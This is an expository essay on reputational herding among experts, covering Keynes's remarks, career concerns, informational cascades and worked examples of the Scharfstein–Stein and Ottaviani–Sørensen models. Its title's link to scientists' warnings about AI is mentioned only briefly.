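# Why shared mistakes are safe for an expert's reputation, and what this means for scientists' warnings about advanced AI

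## Keynes's remark and the idea of a reputation for competence

Reputational herding means copying other experts' public position, regardless of one's own evidence, in order to look competent. It can arise wherever outsiders cannot judge an expert's skill directly and have to infer it from the expert's record. A mistake is weaker evidence that an expert lacks skill if the whole profession made it than if the expert made it alone, so experts who know this have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. Economists have studied the problem mostly among fund managers, analysts and forecasters, but it also bears on scientists who are deciding whether to warn the public about advanced AI. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modeled it formally in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, but the best-known statements of the idea are older and come from the British economist John Maynard Keynes.

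### Keynes on bankers and investors

In August 1931, a month after a banking crisis in Germany, Keynes wrote *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values*, which he included in *Essays in Persuasion*. The essay concerns the safety margin that banks keep by lending a customer only part of the value of the asset that secures the loan. Keynes gave 20 to 30 per cent as the customary margin for marketable assets. By the summer of 1931, leading shares had fallen by an average of 40 to 50 per cent in most countries. A bank that had lent £70 against £100 of shares might now hold £55 of security for a £70 debt.

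Bankers had not seen this coming, and some had even welcomed the fall in prices. Keynes remarked that a banker was "sound" less because of foresight than because, when ruin came, he was "ruined in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so nobody could really blame him.

Elsewhere in the essay, Keynes granted that individual bankers were not responsible for the collapse in prices and that very few people had foreseen it. If so, it is reasonable to spare them some of the blame, since a banker who missed what nearly everyone missed may still be able. But the same leniency also protects a banker who saw the danger and went along anyway.

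Keynes returned to the subject five years later, in chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He argued that most professional investors spend their effort guessing what the market will think a few months ahead. He then explained why a skilled investor would struggle to make large profits by ignoring this game and buying for the long term. Long-term forecasting is very hard, people want quick results, and an investor who means to sit out market swings cannot safely borrow much. His last reason was that where committees, boards or banks manage the money, the long-term investor attracts the most criticism, despite doing the most for the public interest. Such an investor is bound to look rash to average opinion. Success will only confirm that impression, and failure in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely, will meet with little mercy. He concluded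 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

Keynes had first-hand experience of such bodies. He was bursar of King's College, Cambridge, and, according to MacTutor's *John Maynard Keynes*, chaired the National Mutual life insurance company from 1921 to 1938. But he presented the remark as worldly wisdom and gave no data to support it.

The passage combines three claims: failing along with others harms an expert's reputation little, failing alone harms it a great deal, and succeeding alone may not help it and could even harm it. Keynes did not discuss lone success in the 1931 essay; he added that claim in the *General Theory*.

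The claim about lone success is much the strongest of the three. If it is false, an expert who is confident enough still has good reason to speak, because someone 95 per cent sure that the crowd is wrong runs only a small risk of failing alone and can expect credit for being right. If it is true, an expert who cares only about reputation should keep quiet even when certain that a danger is real. The claim is also counterintuitive, since a person who saw what everyone else missed would seem to have shown some skill. Proof that people forgive shared mistakes would therefore not establish it. Testing it requires comparing how observers rate a lone success with how they rate a shared failure.

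### Career concerns and Bayes' rule

Economists usually trace the theory of reputation for competence to Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, published in 1982 and again in 1999. In Holmström's model, nobody knows how able a manager is, including the manager. Each year's result is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the result, which they use to estimate ability and set future pay. The manager therefore has a reason to work hard even without a bonus, because employers will take a good result partly as a sign of ability. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it when they judge the result, but the manager still has to supply it, because a poor result from slacking would look like a lack of ability. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the paper and found its results qualitatively unchanged.

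This incentive is called career concerns. People manage whatever observers can use to judge their ability, which is effort for Holmström's manager and the opinion itself for an adviser or forecaster. The idea is still in common use. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), a paper on experts with conflicts of interest, takes as given that career concerns distort professional advice even when the truth later comes out, and that they can make transparency backfire by encouraging conformism.

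Inferring ability from results is an exercise in probability, and the tool for it is Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how far to change a belief in the light of new evidence. Suppose that a bank is considering a loan to a copper-mining company. On the public facts the company is as likely to be sound as unsound, so the prior belief, the one held before any new evidence, is 50 per cent. Angela, who advises the bank, has talked to one of the company's engineers and come away with a favourable impression. Impressions of this kind are right 70 per cent of the time. The conversation is Angela's private signal, a piece of evidence that others cannot see directly. Her posterior belief, the one she should hold after taking it into account, is

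P(sound, given a favourable impression) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

Of 200 such companies, 100 are sound and 100 are unsound. 70 of the sound companies and 30 of the unsound ones make a favourable impression, so 70 out of every 100 favourable impressions come from sound companies. An unfavourable impression would have lowered Angela's belief that the company was sound to 30 per cent, and one impression of each kind would have left it at 50 per cent.

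The same rule applies to people. An expert's reputation, written θ, is the probability that observers assign to the expert being competent. They revise it after each success or failure. In an example with invented figures, a board thinks 80 per cent of fund managers are competent. When managers go against the crowd, the competent ones succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. When the crowd fails, competent and incompetent managers who followed it fail alike. How the board interprets a lone success depends on which kind of manager it thinks is more likely to go against the crowd. The table gives the manager's reputation after each outcome, starting from 80 per cent.

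| Outcome | Board thinks 5% of competent and 50% of incompetent managers go against the crowd | Board thinks 5% of both kinds do |
|---|---|---|
| Failed with everyone else | 88% | 80% |
| Succeeded alone | 38% | 86% |
| Failed alone | 21% | 73% |

Whichever view the board takes, failing alone is worse for a manager's reputation than failing with everyone else. Succeeding alone does damage only if the board already regards unconventional choices as a sign of incompetence. In that case the manager would have done better to fail with everyone else, as Keynes wrote. He assumed a board of this kind, which considers the long-term investor rash from the start. No one in the example is being irrational. How common such boards are is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between professions.

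### Two reasons for the same silence

An expert may withhold contrary evidence for reasons other than protecting a reputation. Suppose the bank's advisers in the copper mine example give their opinions in turn. Angela approves the loan, and so does Bob, whose own source is as reliable as hers. Claire, whose source is also right 70 per cent of the time, has an unfavourable impression of the company but raises no objection.

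Claire may have approved the loan simply because the arithmetic favoured it. Angela's approval shows that she had a favourable impression. Bob's approval is less informative, because an unfavourable impression would have cancelled out Angela's and he would have tossed a coin. He would therefore approve 85 per cent of the time if the company were sound and 65 per cent of the time if it were not. When Claire combines the two approvals with her own unfavourable impression, there is still about a 57 per cent chance that the company is sound, so she approves the loan and believes that she is right to do so.

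This is an informational cascade. The example, apart from the mine and the numbers, comes from *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001). *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice is the same whatever their private signal. A cascade can form without anyone punishing dissenters. The 2021 paper gives the example of patients on a transplant list, who have no professional standing to lose, turning down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue did.

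If Claire's source is instead right nine times in ten, the same calculation puts the chance that the company is sound at only 25 per cent. On the evidence, she ought to object. But the bank will judge her by how the loan turns out. If she objects and the mine prospers, she alone will have been wrong, whereas if she approves and the mine fails, three advisers will have been wrong together. Approving for that reason is reputational herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that such conformity "preserves the fog" around an expert's ability.

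The minutes of the meeting would be the same whether Claire approved because she trusted her colleagues' judgement or because she feared for her reputation. In a secret ballot, she would still approve if she trusted their judgement, but would vote against if she had only feared for her reputation. New public evidence would also affect the two cases differently. A cascade rests on very little information, so a modest piece of news can break it. An expert who is protecting a reputation may already believe the bad news and be waiting for others to say it first.

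In both cases the people who come after Claire learn nothing from her approval, and that can make a consensus look far better founded than it is. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that even with very weak signals, a cascade starts within the first four people more than 93 per cent of the time. If each signal is right 55 per cent of the time, a person deciding alone errs with probability 0.45, and the cascade settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.434. A hundred people in agreement are then barely more reliable than one. They also show that if Claire cared as much about everyone else's decisions as about her own, she would usually object, even while thinking the majority was probably right, because objecting is the only way to give others her evidence. So silence leaves others worse informed even when no one is hiding anything for personal advantage.

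Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that reputational herding and cascades can each occur without the other. Suppose one manager invests on a good signal and a second then receives a bad one. The two signals cancel, so the odds of success return to where they began. If the project is worth taking at those odds, someone investing their own money would follow the first manager whatever their own signal was. A manager who cares only about reputation may, under some conditions, act on the bad signal instead, and so reveal information that a cascade would have hidden. If the project is not worth taking at those odds, someone investing their own money would stay out after a bad signal, but a manager who cares only about reputation may still invest, provided that competent managers tend to make the same mistakes.

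The two are harder to tell apart in practice. Investors may also act alike without copying each other, because they have all read the same news. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this spurious herding, and their example is a rise in interest rates that leads everyone to sell shares at once. A researcher can try to subtract such common reactions from the trading record. Any similarity that remains could come from a cascade, concern for reputation, or a pay scheme that rewards managers for staying close to their rivals, and Bikhchandani and Sharma think it will be difficult to tell which without data on what the investors privately expected.

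## The Scharfstein–Stein model step by step

Scharfstein and Stein's model separates concern for reputation from trust in colleagues' judgement. The managers in it care only about how competent they look, not about an investment's returns, so if they copy someone more than the evidence warrants, concern for reputation must be the reason.

### Players, timing and signals

The model has two managers, A and B, who work for different firms. Each must decide whether to invest in the same kind of project, such as a new cost-saving technology. The project makes money if the state of the world is good and loses money if it is bad. A manager who doesn't invest makes nothing either way. Everyone agrees at the start that the good state has probability α. A decides first, and B sees A's decision before deciding. The state then becomes public, and employers revise their opinions of both managers.

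Managers A and B are each either smart or dumb. Their employers initially believe that each is smart with probability θ. The managers do not know their own type, so each also assigns probability θ to being smart.

Before deciding, each manager receives a private signal, which is either good or bad. A smart manager gets a good signal with probability p in the good state and a lower probability, q, in the bad state, so the signal is informative. A dumb manager gets a good signal with the same probability, z, in both states, so the signal is pure noise, but the manager cannot know that.

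Scharfstein and Stein set z so that smart and dumb managers get good signals equally often overall:

z = αp + (1 − α)q.

*Discussion* (2011), a series of blog posts on the paper, gives an example. If the two states are equally likely, p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, smart managers get good signals 70 per cent of the time, so z must be 0.7 for dumb managers to get them equally often. If z were 0.5 instead, smart managers would get good signals more often than dumb ones in both states. A good signal would then be a clue to ability, and every manager would want to claim to have had one.

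Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, explains that smart managers each see part of the same truth, whereas dumb managers see unrelated noise. Suppose the maker of the new technology tested it during an unusually mild winter. Smart managers who studied the results would all be too optimistic, while dumb managers, unable to understand the results, might form any opinion.

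Employers in the model know all these probabilities and apply Bayes' rule correctly. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, points out that game-theoretic models of expertise generally require experts and non-experts to agree on how signals relate to the truth. This is a strong assumption, because real observers seldom know how often a competent expert in a given field is right, or how often competent experts are wrong together.

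### Why A reports honestly

This numerical example assumes that the two states are equally likely, half of all managers are smart, and smart managers are right 80 per cent of the time in either state. In the model's notation, p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and α = θ = z = 0.5. All the figures below were calculated for this report from the model's assumptions, and none comes from the 1990 article.

Of 200 managers, 100 are smart and 100 are dumb. Eighty of the smart ones get the right signal, and 50 of the dumb ones get it by luck. If employers believe that A acted on A's own signal, A's reputation will be 80/130, or 0.62, when the decision proves right and 20/70, or 0.29, when it proves wrong.

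A may be dumb, so A's signal is right with probability 0.65 rather than 0.8. By following the signal, A can expect a reputation of

0.65 × 80/130 + 0.35 × 20/70 = 0.50.

By doing the opposite, A can expect only

0.35 × 80/130 + 0.65 × 20/70 = 0.40.

So A follows the signal. In general, A will invest after a good signal if

m × R(invest, good) + (1 − m) × R(invest, bad) ≥ m × R(decline, good) + (1 − m) × R(decline, bad).

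Here m is the probability of the good state after A sees a good signal, and R is A's reputation after each combination of decision and state. A matching condition applies when A sees a bad signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen confirm that both conditions hold whenever smart and dumb managers get good signals equally often.

Scharfstein and Stein's formulas also show that A's honesty depends on how uncertain the state is beforehand. With the other numbers unchanged, A reports honestly as long as α, the prior probability of the good state, lies between 0.35 and 0.65. If α is above 0.65, A still thinks the good state is more likely even after a bad signal. A then does best to invest whatever the signal, even though nobody else has spoken yet.

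### Why B copies A

Now suppose A has invested, which shows everyone that A's signal was good, but B's signal is bad. Suppose also that two smart managers always get the same signal, which is the most extreme form of correlation. Assume for now that employers treat B's decision as an honest report of B's signal.

This example uses 1,600 hypothetical pairs of managers, A and B, with 800 pairs in the good state and 800 in the bad state. In each state, both managers are smart in 200 pairs, only A is smart in 200, only B is smart in 200, and neither is smart in 200. A has a good signal in half of the 1,600 pairs, and the table sorts those 800 by B's signal.

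| B's signal turns out | Pairs with a smart B | Pairs with a dumb B | B's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and so does A's | 240 | 130 | 0.65 |
| Right, but A's is wrong | 80 | 70 | 0.53 |
| Wrong, and so does A's | 60 | 70 | 0.46 |
| Wrong, but A's is right | 20 | 130 | 0.13 |

B is right alone only if the state is bad, A got a good signal and B got a bad one. This never happens when both managers are smart, because they would have had the same signal. When only B is smart, the dumb A gets a good signal in 100 pairs, and the smart B correctly gets a bad signal in 80 of those. In another 70 cases, B is dumb but lucky. B is therefore smart in 80 of the 150 cases, which gives B a reputation of 0.53.

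B gains from being right, whether or not A is right too. But B also looks better for having agreed with A, both after a success (0.65 against 0.53) and after a failure (0.46 against 0.13). Scharfstein and Stein called the second gap "sharing the blame". If both managers are wrong, they may both be smart and have seen the same misleading evidence, but employers can't explain B's mistake that way if A was right.

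With one good signal and one bad, the evidence cancels out and the two states are equally likely again. If B honestly declines to invest, B has an even chance of being right alone or wrong alone, and can expect a reputation of

(0.53 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.33.

If B copies A and invests, B will be either right with A or wrong with A, and can expect

(0.65 + 0.46) / 2 = 0.56.

So B invests. B has no reason to think A is more likely to be right, so this is not an informational cascade. B doesn't have to be risk-averse either, because B compares only the average result of each choice.

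A shorter calculation also gives 0.33. Two smart managers never disagree, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is dumb. Either only A is smart, only B is smart, or neither is, and these three cases are equally likely here. B is smart in just one of them, so the disagreement lowers B's reputation by a third, from 0.50 to 0.33, before anyone knows who was right.

If B's signal had been good, B's expected reputation would have been 0.60 from investing and 0.24 from declining. B therefore invests whether the signal is good or bad. If A had declined, B would have declined too, for the same reasons.

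This rules out an honest B in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a stable pattern in which nobody could do better by acting differently and observers' beliefs match how people really act. In a separating equilibrium, experts with different signals act differently, so observers can work out the signal from the action. A behaves this way, but B cannot do so in equilibrium, because if employers trusted B to be honest, a B with a contrary signal would copy A anyway. Partial honesty would not last either. If employers expected some Bs with contrary signals to copy and others to speak up, a B who copied could still expect a reputation of between 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.33 for one who spoke up.

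### What correlated errors contribute

Suppose instead that smart managers are still right 80 per cent of the time but that their mistakes are independent. Two smart managers would then get the same signal 68 per cent of the time, mostly because both were right. Once employers know the true state, they learn nothing more about B from A's record. B's reputation becomes 0.62 after a success and 0.29 after a failure, whether or not A had the same result, and the same figures apply to A.

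| B's situation | Smart managers always get the same signal | Smart managers err independently |
|---|---|---|
| Right with A | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Right alone | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Wrong with A | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Wrong alone | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Contrary signal, B reports it honestly | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Contrary signal, B copies A | 0.56 | 0.45 |

If B's signal contradicts A's, B still considers the two states equally likely, so either choice gives B an even chance of ending with a reputation of 0.62 or 0.29. B is therefore indifferent between the choices and may as well be honest.

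Scharfstein and Stein concluded that this kind of herding requires smart managers' errors to be at least partly correlated, which Ottaviani and Sørensen later disputed. In the example, a modest correlation is enough to make B copy. If two smart managers share the same evidence a quarter of the time and otherwise err independently, a B with a contrary signal can expect 0.43 from honesty and 0.48 from copying. The advantage of copying is smaller than before, but B still copies because the model includes nothing to offset it. A manager with even a small stake in the project, or some pride in being honest, might act on the contrary signal instead.

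### What happens when everyone expects copying

Employers who understand B's incentives know that B would have invested with either signal, so they learn nothing from the decision. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which experts with different signals act alike. B's reputation stays at θ, which is 0.50 here, whether the project succeeds or fails.

The figures of 0.65 and 0.46 therefore describe what B could gain by fooling trusting employers, and they no longer apply once employers realize that B is copying. B still copies, because dissent would be worse. Bayes' rule does not determine what employers should conclude from a dissent they never expected. If they take it as an honest report of a contrary signal, B's reputation will be 0.53 or 0.13, averaging 0.33, whereas copying guarantees B 0.50.

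A gets no such protection. Employers know that A acted on a real signal, so A's reputation rises to 0.62 after a success or falls to 0.29 after a failure. B's investing too does not reduce that fall, because B would have copied A whatever B's own signal was. In equilibrium, A therefore takes all the blame for a failure that the two appear to share, and only the first expert to commit to a view bears this risk.

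Before seeing any signal, B expects the same average reputation from honesty as from copying. An honest B would agree with A five times in eight, with an expected reputation of 0.60, and disagree three times in eight, with an expected reputation of 0.33. The average is 0.50, so B would lose nothing by promising in advance to be honest. But employers could not rely on the promise, because B would want to break it whenever the signals differed.

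The model has other equilibria besides copying. Moreno de Barreda notes that statements in the model carry no direct penalty, so there is always an equilibrium in which observers ignore them and experts have no reason to make them informative. B could also do the opposite of A every time, and employers would learn just as little. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, Scharfstein and Stein avoided these equilibria by assuming that managers respond to their signals in the way that is best for the firms' owners.

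The owners may still lose money when B copies A. Suppose the project gains £10 million in the good state and loses £12 million in the bad one. After A's good signal alone, the probability of the good state is 0.65 and the project is worth £2.3 million on average, so A is right to invest. If B's signal is bad, the two states are equally likely and the project loses £1 million on average, but B invests anyway. This happens in three of every eight cases in which A invests. Scharfstein and Stein describe such mimicry as inefficient for society but rational for managers who care about their reputations in the labour market.

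### Testing Keynes's strongest claim

Keynes thought that an expert's reputation could fare better after a shared failure than after a lone success. In the example so far, it fares slightly worse. A shared failure leaves B's reputation at 0.50, while a lone success would raise it to 0.53.

That small reward does little to encourage dissent. Suppose B had better evidence than employers realised, and so could be more than 50 per cent sure that A was wrong. Disagreeing with A would put B's reputation at 0.53 if B was right and 0.13 if B was wrong, while copying A would leave it at 0.50 either way. B would have to be about 92 per cent sure that A was wrong for disagreeing to match copying on average.

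With other numbers, even certainty would not be enough. The effect of a lone success on B's reputation can be split into two steps, again for the symmetric case in which smart managers always get the same signal. The disagreement comes first. It rules out the possibility that both managers are smart, and lowers B's reputation from θ to

θ(1 − θ) / (1 − θ²) = θ / (1 + θ).

Then the state becomes known, and B turns out to have been right. A smart B is right with probability p, while the disagreeing Bs as a group are right half the time. The success therefore multiplies B's reputation by p divided by one half, or 2p:

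reputation after a lone success = 2θp / (1 + θ).

This is lower than θ when 2p is less than 1 + θ, that is, when

θ > 2p − 1.

This condition, like the figures, is this report's own calculation from the model. It assumes that employers believe a dissenter has reported his signal honestly. When the condition holds, Keynes's strongest claim is true: B would do better to fail with A, and keep a reputation of θ, than to succeed alone.

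With θ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, θ is below the threshold of 0.6, so the claim fails. The disagreement lowers B's reputation from 0.50 to 0.33, and the success raises it to 0.53. When θ = 0.8 and p = 0.6, employers think well of most managers but know that even smart ones are wrong 40 per cent of the time. The threshold is then only 0.2, so the claim holds. The disagreement lowers B's reputation from 0.80 to 0.44, and the success raises it only to 0.53. If B had failed along with A, B's reputation would still be 0.80.

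In the second case, employers started out fairly sure that both managers were smart, so the disagreement came as a shock. The success did little to restore their confidence, because in such an uncertain business a dumb manager would have been right almost as often as a smart one. The claim is therefore most likely to hold where experts are highly regarded but work on questions that even the best of them often get wrong. θ has to exceed 0.5 if smart experts are right 75 per cent of the time, and 0.9 if they are right 95 per cent of the time. Keynes's remark is more plausible for long-term investment than for a field where competent people rarely make mistakes.

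The earlier example of the fund managers and their board gave a similar result, but it assumed that the board already associated dissent with incompetence. Here that association follows from the model, because when everyone reports honestly, a dumb B disagrees with A more often than a smart B does. An employer is therefore right to treat dissent as a bad sign. If θ is 0.8, a dumb B disagrees with A half the time. A smart B disagrees only one time in ten, because A is dumb one time in five and, when dumb, gets a different signal from B's half the time.

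The result depends on correlated errors. If smart managers erred independently, a lone success would always raise B's reputation in this symmetric case, for example from 0.80 to 0.83 with θ = 0.8 and p = 0.6. To judge whether Keynes's claim applies to a real profession, one would therefore need to know how often its competent members are wrong, and how often they are wrong at the same time and for the same reason.

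### Companies, stock markets and meetings

Scharfstein and Stein applied the model to corporate investment, the stock market and decisions inside firms. The cost-saving technology is their example of corporate investment, according to *Discussion*. They asked how well firms' total investment reflects everything their managers know. In the worked example, it reflects very little, because any later manager would face the same choice as B. A whole industry could adopt the technology because A had one good signal, which is right 65 per cent of the time.

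Their stock market example is the period before the crash of 19 October 1987. As *Discussion* retells it, most professionals thought share prices were too high, yet few were keen to sell. They would be among the few to miss out if they sold and the market kept rising, whereas if they stayed in and it fell, they could take comfort that everyone else had lost money too.

This example illustrates the motive well, but the model does not fit it perfectly. B copies A because A's decision reveals that A did receive a good signal, whereas the professionals of 1987 seem to have known that their colleagues shared their doubts. The model also assumes that the price of the investment stays the same however many people want it. Bikhchandani and Sharma object to the same assumption in the basic cascade models. They think it may be reasonable for foreign direct investment under a fixed exchange rate, but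 not for shares or bonds, whose prices change as the first investors buy. A fund manager who copies others into a rising market pays more than they did, whereas B pays the same price as A.

Prices matter less inside a firm. Suppose A and B are colleagues who give their opinions in turn at a meeting, and their boss will judge both by how the project turns out. B then has the same reason as before to agree with A. The boss could remove that reason by asking both for a written opinion before either has heard the other. In the worked example, B could then expect a reputation of 0.50 from reporting the signal honestly but only 0.36 from reporting the opposite, because B could no longer tell which answer would match A's.

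## When experts hide their evidence and when they reveal it

Scharfstein and Stein concluded that reputational herding requires correlated errors. Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this conclusion depends on a special assumption about the starting odds. Without that assumption, experts with independent evidence can herd too.

### The special starting odds

The assumption is the equation that keeps a good signal from being a clue to ability:

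z = αp + (1 − α)q.

Here p, q and z describe the managers and α describes the project, so there is no reason for their values to satisfy the equation. If dumb managers get good signals half the time and smart managers are right 80 per cent of the time in either state, the equation holds only when the good state has a probability of exactly 0.5.

If the starting probability is exactly 0.5 and errors are independent, B is indifferent between honesty and copying when B's signal contradicts A's, so any small push towards A will make B copy. In the 1990 article, correlated errors provided that push, but a small shift in the starting probability towards A has the same effect.

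Suppose the good state has a probability of 0.6, half of all managers are smart, smart managers are right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A still reports honestly, because a bad signal would lower A's estimate of the good state to 0.45. Now A invests and B gets a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so B still thinks the good state is 60 per cent likely. If employers trust B to be honest, B's reputation will again be 80/130 after a correct decision and 20/70 after a wrong one. By declining, as the signal suggests, B can expect a reputation of

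0.4 × 80/130 + 0.6 × 20/70 = 0.42.

By copying A, B can expect

0.6 × 80/130 + 0.4 × 20/70 = 0.48.

So B copies A. If A had declined and B had a good signal, the evidence would again cancel out, leaving the odds at 60 per cent, and B would invest despite A's example. B therefore hides contrary evidence only when A has made the choice the odds already favoured. With these numbers, B hides evidence about 23 per cent of the time.

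Even odds do not prevent herding for long either. Suppose α is 0.5, errors are independent, and A and B both honestly invest. A third manager, C, then gets a bad signal. It cancels out one of the two good signals, and the remaining good signal makes the good state 65 per cent likely. C expects a reputation of 0.50 from copying and 0.40 from honesty, so C copies. If A and B had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out and C would have been in A's original position. Two managers in a row will eventually agree, and Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that herding is certain in a long enough line of managers, whatever the starting odds.

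They also tried adding a neutral signal, which smart and dumb managers get equally often. With even odds, none of the three signals is then a clue to ability, as Scharfstein and Stein wanted. But if the neutral signal comes one time in five and smart managers' other signals are right 80 per cent of the time, B follows A whichever signal B gets, even though errors are independent.

The correction makes herding more common, but it also changes the reason for it. With correlated errors and even odds, B copied A because a shared failure would hurt B's reputation less than failing alone. In the example with odds of 60 per cent, B copies A because investing is more likely to be right, and failing alongside A would be no less damaging to B's reputation.

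Such copying may suit the firm's owners. If the project gains £10 million in the good state and loses £12 million in the bad one, and the good state has a 60 per cent chance, investing earns £1.2 million on average. But if the possible loss is £16 million, investing loses £0.4 million on average. B still invests, because employers in the model reward B for being right and give no extra credit for being right about a large loss. An expert in B's position will therefore back the more likely outcome, however bad the other one would be.

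### Scharfstein and Stein's reply

Scharfstein and Stein replied in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*, in June 2000. They used a strong definition of herding, in which the second expert "always ignores his own information and follows agent 1". The example with odds of 60 per cent does not meet this definition, because B contradicts A when A declines. The original model does meet it, because with correlated errors and even odds B follows A whether or not A declines. This defence is fair as long as there are only two possible signals, and Ottaviani and Sørensen had already granted that correlation produces a stronger form of herding in that case.

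The defence is weaker once evidence can vary in strength. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert's signal as any number between −1 and 1. Its sign shows which way the evidence points, and its distance from zero shows how strong the evidence is. Experts do not know their own ability, and their errors are independent. The audience hears a report, later learns the truth, and revises its opinion of the expert.

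In this model an expert can convey at most the direction of the evidence, not its strength. When opinion is evenly divided, an expert who claims strong evidence would lose more reputation by being wrong than they would gain by being right, so they are tempted to understate their evidence. When opinion leans heavily one way, every expert is tempted to claim evidence on the popular side. The audience knows this and stops believing claims about strength. Ottaviani and Sørensen open their article with a remark from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that economists predict the direction of events better than their magnitude.

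In their worked example, the audience starts at 50 per cent and the first expert's report moves it to 62.5 per cent. A second expert's report can be informative only if the audience's belief is between about 49.3 and 50.7 per cent. So the second expert follows the first, whichever way the first reported, and so does everyone after that. This meets Scharfstein and Stein's strong definition of herding, even though the experts' errors are uncorrelated. The profession agrees on a view that has a 37.5 per cent chance of being wrong, and more experts agreeing does not change that figure.

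Strong priors make the problem worse. In the example, once the audience is more than two-thirds sure of one answer, no expert can be informative, however good their reputation. But this result assumes that evidence is never overwhelming and that experts have no idea how good they are.

### Experts who know something about their own ability

In a 1994 article on security analysts, *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, Brett Trueman dropped the assumption that experts don't know their own ability. Experts who know they are good want to set themselves apart from those who are not. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if experts know their ability perfectly and their errors are independent, there is always an equilibrium in which smart experts report honestly, however one-sided opinion is.

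A single expert is assessing a project that everyone thinks is 80 per cent likely to succeed. As before, half of all experts are smart, and smart ones are right 80 per cent of the time. An expert who did not know their own ability would still put the chance of success at 68 per cent after a bad signal, and so would endorse the project.

If experts do know their own ability, smart experts with a bad signal object to the project. Dumb experts know that their signals are worthless and would like to bet on success by endorsing it. But if they all did, only smart experts would ever object, and objecting would prove ability. So in equilibrium dumb experts also object about 29 per cent of the time, which makes the two choices equally attractive to them. The resulting reputations, starting from 0.50, are as follows.

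| The expert's opinion | Project succeeds | Project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the project | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Objected | 0.40 | 0.73 |

This reverses Keynes's ranking of failures. An expert who wrongly went along with the common view has a reputation of 0.22, compared with 0.40 for one who wrongly objected. When the project fails, four out of five smart experts will have objected, so most of those who endorsed it are dumb. A wrong objection damages a reputation less because smart experts with a misleading signal also object.

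Few experts know their own ability this well. In *Herding over the Career* (1999), Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier changed Scharfstein and Stein's model so that managers have private but imperfect information about their own ability. A manager whose information is encouraging is "promising", and has a better chance of being smart than employers realize. When smart managers' errors are perfectly correlated, B copies A only if this private information is imprecise enough.

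Ottaviani and Sørensen worked out how good a promising manager's chance of being smart has to be before B stops copying, assuming even odds. With perfectly correlated errors, the threshold is

θ / (1 − θ(1 − θ)),

and with independent errors it is

θ / (1 − θ(1 − θ)(1 − 4p(1 − p))).

With θ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the thresholds are about 0.67 and 0.55.

| Promising B's private chance of being smart | Errors independent | Errors perfectly correlated |
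|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | B copies A | B copies A |
| Between 0.55 and 0.67 | B's evidence can come out | B copies A |
| Above 0.67 | B's evidence can come out | B's evidence can come out |

Between the two thresholds, experts herd only because their errors are correlated, which lets them share the blame. Suppose B is promising, with a 60 per cent chance of being smart, and has evidence against A. Copying A keeps B's expected reputation at 0.50. If B speaks up and employers realize that B is promising, B's expected reputation is 0.55 when errors are independent but only 0.43 when they are perfectly correlated.

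The range is wider where experts have high standing but work on hard questions. With θ = 0.8 and p = 0.6, it runs from 0.81 to 0.95. Almost any promising expert could safely speak if errors were independent, but only those who are nearly certain of their own ability can do so when errors are perfectly correlated.

Correlated errors can lead an expert to hide even conclusive evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a case in which experts occasionally receive a signal that settles the question, but nobody else can inspect it. If errors are independent, an expert who knows that the others are wrong will contradict them, and the audience eventually learns the truth. If errors are perfectly correlated, B may keep quiet. If smart experts get conclusive evidence one time in five and dumb ones one time in ten, B will suppress it whenever A's reputation is above about 0.53. B knows that the outcome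 will prove A wrong, but the audience will reason that if A is smart, B's different evidence means B is dumb.

Experts with self-knowledge are still not fully honest. Even above the thresholds, some unpromising managers contradict A just to look promising, though the firm would be better off if they followed A. Because of this anti-herding, an audience cannot take every dissent as a sign of strong contrary evidence.

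### The pull of what the audience already believes

An expert can feel pressure to conform even when no colleague has spoken. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study a single expert whose audience already has an opinion. They find that if the audience expects complete honesty, the expert will usually gain by distorting the report, and in their main examples the expert shifts it towards what the audience already believes. Extreme claims are risky because they look like the result of poor information.

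Suppose the public expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent, and a forecaster has private evidence pointing to 6 per cent. If both deserve equal weight, the forecaster's best estimate is 4 per cent. The public will judge the quality of the evidence by how close it comes to the actual figure, so the forecaster does best to claim that the evidence pointed to 4 per cent. People who believe this will average the 4 with their own 2, not knowing that the forecaster has already averaged in the public's expectation, and will expect growth of 3 per cent.

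Listeners who understand the forecaster's incentive will correct for it. The forecaster then cannot convey an exact figure, and listeners may learn at most whether the evidence pointed above or below 2 per cent. They lose information, but their view is not systematically biased. Systematic bias should therefore appear mainly where listeners take experts at their word.

How much an expert can reveal depends on how settled opinion is. Complete honesty is possible if the audience has no prior leaning at all, or if the expert's signal is always either exactly right or worthless. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that it is impossible in almost every other case with finely graded evidence. In a laboratory experiment, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into Crystal Balls* found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

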